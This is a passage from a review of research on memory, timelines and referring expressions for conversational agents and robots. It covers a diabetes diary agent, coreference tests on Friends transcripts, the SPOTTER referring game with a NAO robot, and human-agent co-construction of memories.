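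The advantage disappeared when the researchers doubled the space. With room for 64 memories, one for each person, an agent that stored only episodes answered all 128 questions correctly, while the two learning agents got about 118 and 124. Leolani's unlimited graph resembles the larger memory, so the experiment gives no reason to make Leolani forget. The experiment may matter for a robot that runs for years on modest hardware.

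Every observation in the Room is also labeled with the identity of what was observed, so the agent never has to solve the problem at the center of Vossen's work, such as working out whether the laptop on the desk is Bob's.

Kim has continued this line of work without Vossen as a co-author. In *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability*, Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026) train an agent that can store up to 512 long-term memories to choose among simple, named rules for answering, exploring and forgetting. In their example, the graph places Sarah in the living room at step 4 and in the kitchen at step 10, but the agent has used the older memory more often. The agent answers "kitchen" if it follows the rule that prefers the newest entry, and "living room" if it follows the rule that prefers the most frequently used one. Their best version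 scored higher than the fixed rules and purely neural agents they compared it with, and a person can still check which rule produced each answer.

### How many bicycle rides?

In the Room, the agent receives a time step with every observation, but people talking about their lives indicate when things happened much less reliably. *A Conversational Agent for Structured Diary Construction* (Vossen, Báez Santamaría and Baier, 2024) describes an agent that asks patients about their days and puts the events on a timeline. The intended users are older people living at home, people with diabetes, and cancer patients whose side effects appear after they leave the hospital. Sensors can detect that someone is walking around the house, but not that they are planning a holiday or how they feel about it.

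The timeline has three periods: before the previous conversation, since then, and the future. The agent starts with the middle period and asks first about plans the patient mentioned last time. It stops when it has enough events for the period and enough details about each event. The developers set these thresholds.

The agent has to keep track of events across conversations. For example, a patient mentions a planned lunch in one conversation, gives its date in another, and says in a third that it never took place. The graph should contain one lunch with three mentions, and the lunch's status should change from unconfirmed to denied. If the software creates a new identifier at each mention, the timeline will show three lunches, one that did not happen and two that might have. The agent cannot check independently whether an event happened, so it accepts what the patient confirms or denies.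 Vossen and colleagues built a first version that follows a script, and left testing for later.

The diabetes project works on the same problem with more data. Stergios Ntanavaras, Maaike de Boer and Vossen describe the data in a 2026 workshop paper, *A Synthetic Conversational Dataset for Type 2 Diabetes Management*. GPT-4 wrote conversations between a lifestyle coach and invented patients from a profile and a short biography of each patient. The conversations are dated over five years, so a program can try to follow a patient's habits through time.

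In the June 2026 talk, Vossen showed how GPT-3.5 extracted activities and conditions from each turn. In one example, Ali, a patient, says he has been needing more insulin lately. The coach asks whether he has been tracking his food intake, and the model lists "tracking food intake" as something Ali currently does, although he confirms this only in the next turn. The prompt asked only for the patient's activities, but the model named "agent", the label for the coach, as the actor 411 times, more often than any patient. Seven times it gave "turn 3" as the time of an event.

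Better models would probably avoid many of these mistakes. Deciding which mentions refer to the same event is harder. A program can count "cycling" and a later "it" as two rides when they are one, or count "cycled Sunday and Monday" as one ride when it means two. Some replies make sense only alongside the previous turn, as when the coach asks a patient with a dry mouth "When do you experience this?" and the patient answers "Morning".

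Julia, another of the invented patients, says that most days she tries to go for a walk in the park or cycle around the neighborhood. It is hard to say how many events Julia mentions here, because she describes a habit, doesn't specify which activity she does on a given day, and says only that she tries. Further grammatical analysis would not show how many walks she took.

Vossen's baseline treated each mention as one event, dated to the day of the conversation, which gave 1,642 activities. This number is a starting point for the software but can't be used to estimate what the patients did, because the baseline counts some activities twice and records others, such as Julia's walks, as a single event on a day when she may not have walked.

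The software found 2,376 time expressions, but only 19 named a point in time, such as "today". Another 622 gave a range, such as "last week", and 716 described something recurring, such as "every day". The remaining 1,019 were vague, such as "sometimes" and "ongoing". A timeline that needs a date for each event would have to invent almost all of the dates.

Vossen lets the graph store repeated events as a series. Julia's walks become one entry of the type "event series", with a frequency and, if necessary, a vague time, and the software can add individual walks later. In his example from a conversation on 22 April 2023, the walking and cycling series both have the vague date of 22 March. Julia never mentioned a month, so the date is an assumption, though the label marks it as imprecise. This is an honest way to record what she said, but a coach cannot tell from it whether she exercised more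 in April than in March.

To learn the frequency, the agent would have to ask. The graph could prompt it to do so, because an unknown frequency is a gap like Karla's unknown country of birth. Vossen lists how much people eat and how long they exercise among the open issues, and calls event instances "an unsolved problem". The same problem had already come up in the *ReferenceNet* study with texts about gun violence, although those texts at least concerned events that had happened.

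Vossen wants to replace the synthetic conversations with natural ones, which would also make the results easier to check. Julia is an invented patient, so the only way to judge whether two mentions refer to the same event is to reread the text GPT-4 generated. A coach could ask a real patient, or compare the timeline with the patient's step counter.

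## How speakers come to refer to the same individuals

People who know each other well stop spelling out whom they are talking about, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell. Jaap Kruijt, who worked with Vossen as a PhD student at VU Amsterdam, starts from this problem in his thesis proposal, *Referring Expressions in Human-Robot Common Ground* (2024). He imagines two friends, Anna and Bob, who often meet at the same bar. They don't know the name of a bartender with a blue beard, so they call him Blue, and they could go on doing so after he changes the beard. A stranger at the next table wouldn't know who Blue is.

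"Blue" is a convention, a way of referring to someone that two speakers have come to share. The convention can break down if a second bartender arrives with blue hair and no beard. Anna and Bob may then keep "Blue" for the first man or switch to "Beard Guy". A robot could confuse the two bartenders if it relied too little on the convention, or fail to recognize the first man under his new name if it relied on the convention too much.

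### Six friends and 395 other people

In *The Role of Common Ground for Referential Expressions in Social Dialogues*, Kruijt and Vossen (2022) looked for this effect in the first two seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, using transcripts annotated with whom each mention refers to. They kept the episodes in order so that a program could learn only from what the characters had already said.

They divided the 401 people mentioned into two groups. The inner circle has 50 members: the six main characters, their families, real celebrities and a few others important enough to have an entry in the database Wikidata. The other 351 form the outer circle. Judy Geller, the mother of two main characters, belongs to the inner circle and is often called just "mom". Debra, who comes up in a single scene, is first called "a woman" and then "her" and "she".

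Kruijt and Vossen expected inner-circle mentions to be harder to interpret for a program without the shared history. In their counts, however, the characters rarely seem as cryptic as Anna and Bob. When inner-circle people first come up in a scene, the speaker uses a name 59 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the outer circle. This is probably partly because scriptwriters have to keep millions of viewers informed.

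They tested SpanBERT, then a leading model for coreference resolution, the task of grouping mentions that refer to the same individual. Coreference resolution is less than referential grounding, since a program can group "Rachel", "Rach" and "she" without linking them to any individual it has stored information about. They tested the model as it was, and then after training on three successively larger sets of earlier episodes. One test episode had 77 inner-circle mentions and 21 outer-circle ones, and the other had 67 and 83. Kruijt (2022) predicted in a poster on the same project, *Evaluation of a Coreference Resolution Model on Mention Patterns with Common Ground*, that training would help most with episodes like the first, where most mentions were inner-circle, because it would supply the missing background.

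The model did score lower on the episode dominated by the inner circle. On B³, a standard measure from 0 to 100 of how well a program's groups match the annotators', it scored 48 there and 58 on the mixed episode. The prediction about training was wrong, since with the most training the score fell to 45 on the inner-circle episode and rose to 65 on the mixed one.

The errors for each circle show why. A missed mention is one the model left out of the right person's group, and a wrong link is one it put in another person's group. The same mention can count as both.

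| Episode | Training on earlier episodes | Inner: missed | Inner: wrong link | Outer: missed | Outer: wrong link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly inner circle | None | 57% | 9% | 57% | 0% |
| Mostly inner circle | Most | 51% | 71% | 43% | 43% |
| Mixed | None | 60% | 30% | 37% | 11% |
| Mixed | Most | 46% | 52% | 17% | 73% |

Training made the model link more mentions, but many of the new links were wrong. Kruijt and Vossen suspect that the model overfit to the earlier episodes, and they conclude that it did not acquire common ground from those episodes.

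They call their main hypothesis partly confirmed, which is generous. Only the mixed episode shows a clear gap between the circles before training. In the other episode, the untrained model missed the same share of mentions for both circles, and annotation errors raise the inner circle's miss rate. The annotations list words such as "and" and "now" as mentions of the character Chandler, which no program should identify as such. These errors make up about 15 percent of the episode's inner-circle mentions. Without them, the four models' average miss rates are about the same for both circles. The errors also lower the episode's overall score, on which the main comparison depends.

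Kruijt and Vossen acknowledge other limits. Most scenes have several speakers, the jokes may make the talk less natural, and characters sometimes point at people who can't be seen in a transcript. They recommend a method that uses more explicit knowledge, but they did not test one, and the study did not use the eKG. Repeating the study with a current language model would provide little evidence, since the model's training text very likely contains a lot about *Friends*.

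### Finding the bald man

A game gives researchers more control than a sitcom. In *SPOTTER*, Kruijt, van Minkelen and colleagues (2024) designed one for two players. Each player has a picture of the same five people, lined up in a different order, and the two have to find the differences by talking. One player, the director, describes each person and gives their position. The other, the matcher, finds the same person in the second picture and gives their position there.

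The game lasts six rounds, each with a new background such as a beach or a fairground. Three characters, the inner circle, appear in every round. In the version with a robot, the robot introduces them at the start as its friends. Two outer-circle characters fill the other places in each round, and each of these appears only once or twice in the game, never in consecutive rounds. Some of them look like one of the friends. For example, there are two bald men with beards, only one of whom is a friend.

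Experiments of this kind with human pairs go back to 1964. People typically begin with long descriptions and shorten them over the rounds. Kruijt and colleagues expected the same for the inner circle. In their example, "a bald man" in the first round becomes "the bald man", then "bald man", and finally "baldie" in the fourth. A second bald man who joins at that point needs a longer description, such as "a bald man with large ears", because the short one already refers to the first man.

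The researchers tried the game in two pilot studies at Dutch children's fairs, with a small humanoid robot called NAO as the matcher. The analysis covers 21 adults, 7 from the first pilot and 14 from the second. It excludes nine others who had not completed all the rounds properly. A researcher in the next cubicle supplied the robot's words. No human pairs played, so the comparison with human conversation relies on earlier experiments with other games.

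The real descriptions did not get shorter, and "Baldie" was only an illustration. In the second pilot, descriptions for the inner circle averaged around eight words. One player used the phrase "a woman with short blond hair and earrings who is smiling" and kept the same structure throughout the game.

To find out whether people had formed conventions anyway, Kruijt and colleagues used a language model to turn each description into numbers representing its meaning. They then scored how similar the descriptions of a character were from one round to the next, with 1 being a perfect match. After a round or two, the descriptions became similar and mostly stayed so, with scores of up to 0.9 in the first pilot and 0.8 in the second. The researchers take this stability as a sign of conventions.

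The repeated descriptions may have a simpler explanation. The woman's face is the same in every round, so a player who had forgotten the earlier rounds would probably mention her short blond hair again. Many players also kept saying "a woman" where "the woman" would have signaled that she was familiar. Kruijt and colleagues suggest that the article had become part of the convention, or that the game was too short for players to switch to "the". But people describing the picture afresh each time would probably also say "a woman". Giving the same players a new partner halfway through would help to distinguish these explanations, since players who had formed a convention with one partner would have a reason to start over with another.

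The way some players told the two circles apart is better evidence of shared history. They said "our friend" and "not our friend", or "another bald man", or described a character as the one they had been seeing all the time. These phrases make sense only to a partner who was there in the earlier rounds.

Outer-circle characters also changed descriptions that had seemed settled. In the second pilot, a bald man with a small beard was the easiest friend to recognize, and people described him in much the same way for four rounds. In round five another bald man appeared, and the similarity score dropped as players had to add details. Similarly, players added a hairstyle to their description of a friend they had called "a boy with glasses" after another man with glasses appeared. By contrast, when the only child in the game appeared in round three, nearly everyone just said "a child". Descriptions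 of strangers were usually longer than those of friends, but these cases suggest that players cared more about possible confusion than about familiarity.

Several things could explain why descriptions stayed long. Players may have thought the robot was not very intelligent. The lookalikes gave them a reason to be specific, and six rounds may have been too few for descriptions to shorten. The robot also replied with sentences like "that one is in place 5 for me" and never used a name or description of its own, because the researchers wanted the players to choose the words. In human pairs, the partner can accept a shorter phrase by repeating it, or suggest one. The pilot results are not enough to separate these explanations, so Kruijt and colleagues planned an online version with human pairs.

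### A robot that plays by itself

In the pilots the robot did not adapt, because a person was doing its part. The software, from the platform that Baier and colleagues describe, stored the sessions with EMISSOR, which can also produce an eKG, but the eKG did not help to identify anyone. The study shows how people talk to a robot, but not whether Vossen's graph could help a robot follow them.

For the next stage, Kruijt designed a robot that could play without a hidden operator. It has a list of all the characters and their visible features. When a player describes someone, the software scores how well the description matches each character's features and how well it matches everything the player has previously called that character. It then averages the two scores to find the best match. If there is a tie, it applies the Rational Speech Act model, a mathematical account of how listeners work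 out what a sensible speaker must have meant. If that fails, the robot can ask the player.

These two sources of evidence can point in opposite directions. Suppose the picture shows two bald men, only one of whom has a beard, and the player can say only "bald" or "beard". (This example and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from Kruijt.) A listener who takes words literally would choose either man with probability 1/2 on hearing "bald", and would always choose the bearded one on hearing "beard". A speaker who chooses words in proportion to how well they work would therefore say "bald" for the bearded man with probability

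0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3,

and for the other man with probability 1, since "beard" does not fit him. On hearing "bald", the robot compares 1/3 with 1 and concludes that the player means the man without a beard, with probability 3/4.

Now suppose that the bearded man is one of the friends, and that the player has called him "bald" for four rounds. His history score might be 1 and the newcomer's 0. If the software averages these with the probabilities above, the friend gets 0.625 and the newcomer 0.375, so the robot chooses the friend. Anna and Bob would treat "Blue" the same way. But the robot would be wrong if the player had stopped thinking about the earlier rounds and was describing only the picture.

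The history resembles the part of an eKG that links mentions to an identifier, but Kruijt's design does not include an eKG. The robot starts with the full cast and their features, so it never has to determine whether a face belongs to somebody new.

He planned to compare a robot that left the choice of words to the player with one that repeated the player's phrases, to see whether taking an active part helps conventions form. His thesis, *The impact of common ground on Referring Expressions in Human-Robot interaction*, followed in 2025. VU Amsterdam's *Robots and Humans Communicate Better by Learning from Each Other’s Language Use* (2025) reports the main findings. People again kept using fairly detailed descriptions, even after longer interactions, and no private language emerged, but understanding improved over time. Kruijt considers context the most important factor. People add detail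 when a description could fit more than one person, and they notice such cases more readily than robots do.

The university's announcement gives no figures, does not distinguish between the two kinds of robot, and does not show who adapted to whom. Better understanding could come from the robot's record of earlier descriptions, or from people learning which words the robot handles well, as the students did when they talked to Leolani.

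Kruijt chose custom-built software over a large language model because he could control and explain its decisions more easily. Researchers outside Vossen's group have since had language models that process images play similar games. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares pairs of such models with human pairs who described abstract shapes to each other. Earlier studies had found that the models come to use the same labels but do not become more efficient over the rounds. The paper concludes that the models' shared labels come from a vocabulary that anyone doing the task would use, not from the partners' history. The similarity scores in SPOTTER do not show which of these explains the labels that people share.

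Each adult in the SPOTTER pilots played only once, so the pilots did not test the harder case for a robot with a long-term memory, in which a player comes back a week later and says "baldie" without any introduction.

### Two spies and a tea service

A name like "Blue" works because both friends remember the same man, but their memories of an evening at the bar may agree much less. In *Human-Agent Co-Construction of Episodic Memories* (2025), Kniele, Donatelli and colleagues, including Vossen, propose a task in which a person and an agent see the same events, tell each other what they remember, and build a joint account. The agent has to sort the details into those in both accounts, those in only one, and those that conflict. It can then decide whether to ask for more, accept an addition or agree to disagree.

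The paper is mainly a proposal, with a small pilot study of the sorting step that involved no live conversation. Kniele and colleagues took existing human descriptions of five wordless comics and had Google's Gemini describe the same comics. The human text stood in for the person's memory and Gemini's for the agent's. Gemini then sorted the details of both. In a second version of each comic, the researchers removed one panel for the human and a different one for the model, since two witnesses rarely see exactly the same things. Four annotators looked for errors in the ten resulting summaries, with two annotators checking each summary.

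Kniele and colleagues found about as many errors with complete comics (33) as with incomplete ones (32), not counting errors they had no specific label for. The most common kind of error, with 39 cases, involved the borders between categories. In one comic, the human described two spies walking "shoulder to shoulder" to a table, while Gemini described them grappling and wrestling on the way. Gemini treated these details as compatible, but both annotators saw a conflict. Kniele and colleagues point out that the spies could have been doing both.

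Another ten errors involved implied information. For example, the human wrote that the spies quickly leave the table, and Gemini wrote that the tea service is abandoned. An annotator counted this as shared information, because an abandoned tea service implies that the spies have left, but Gemini listed two separate details. Gemini also tended to leave out what characters felt or intended, such as "to his surprise", which the researchers expect the human to contribute.

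The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their overlap in marking errors was only 0.18, where 1 is full agreement, even though a single shared word counted as a match. It rose to 0.38 after one annotator reviewed a partner's marks and accepted some overlooked errors. With so little agreement and only ten summaries, we cannot judge from the error counts how good Gemini was at the task, and newer models may do better. The counts do show that people differ on what is a conflict and what is an addition.

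This matters for Leolani, although the pilot did not use an eKG. The robot's conflict queries would miss the discrepancy about the spies, because nobody denied a claim and an ontology is unlikely to treat wrestling and walking shoulder to shoulder as incompatible. Kniele and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the person what they meant, but leave that for a later study. The comics also ensured that both accounts were about the same event, which the diary agent cannot assume.
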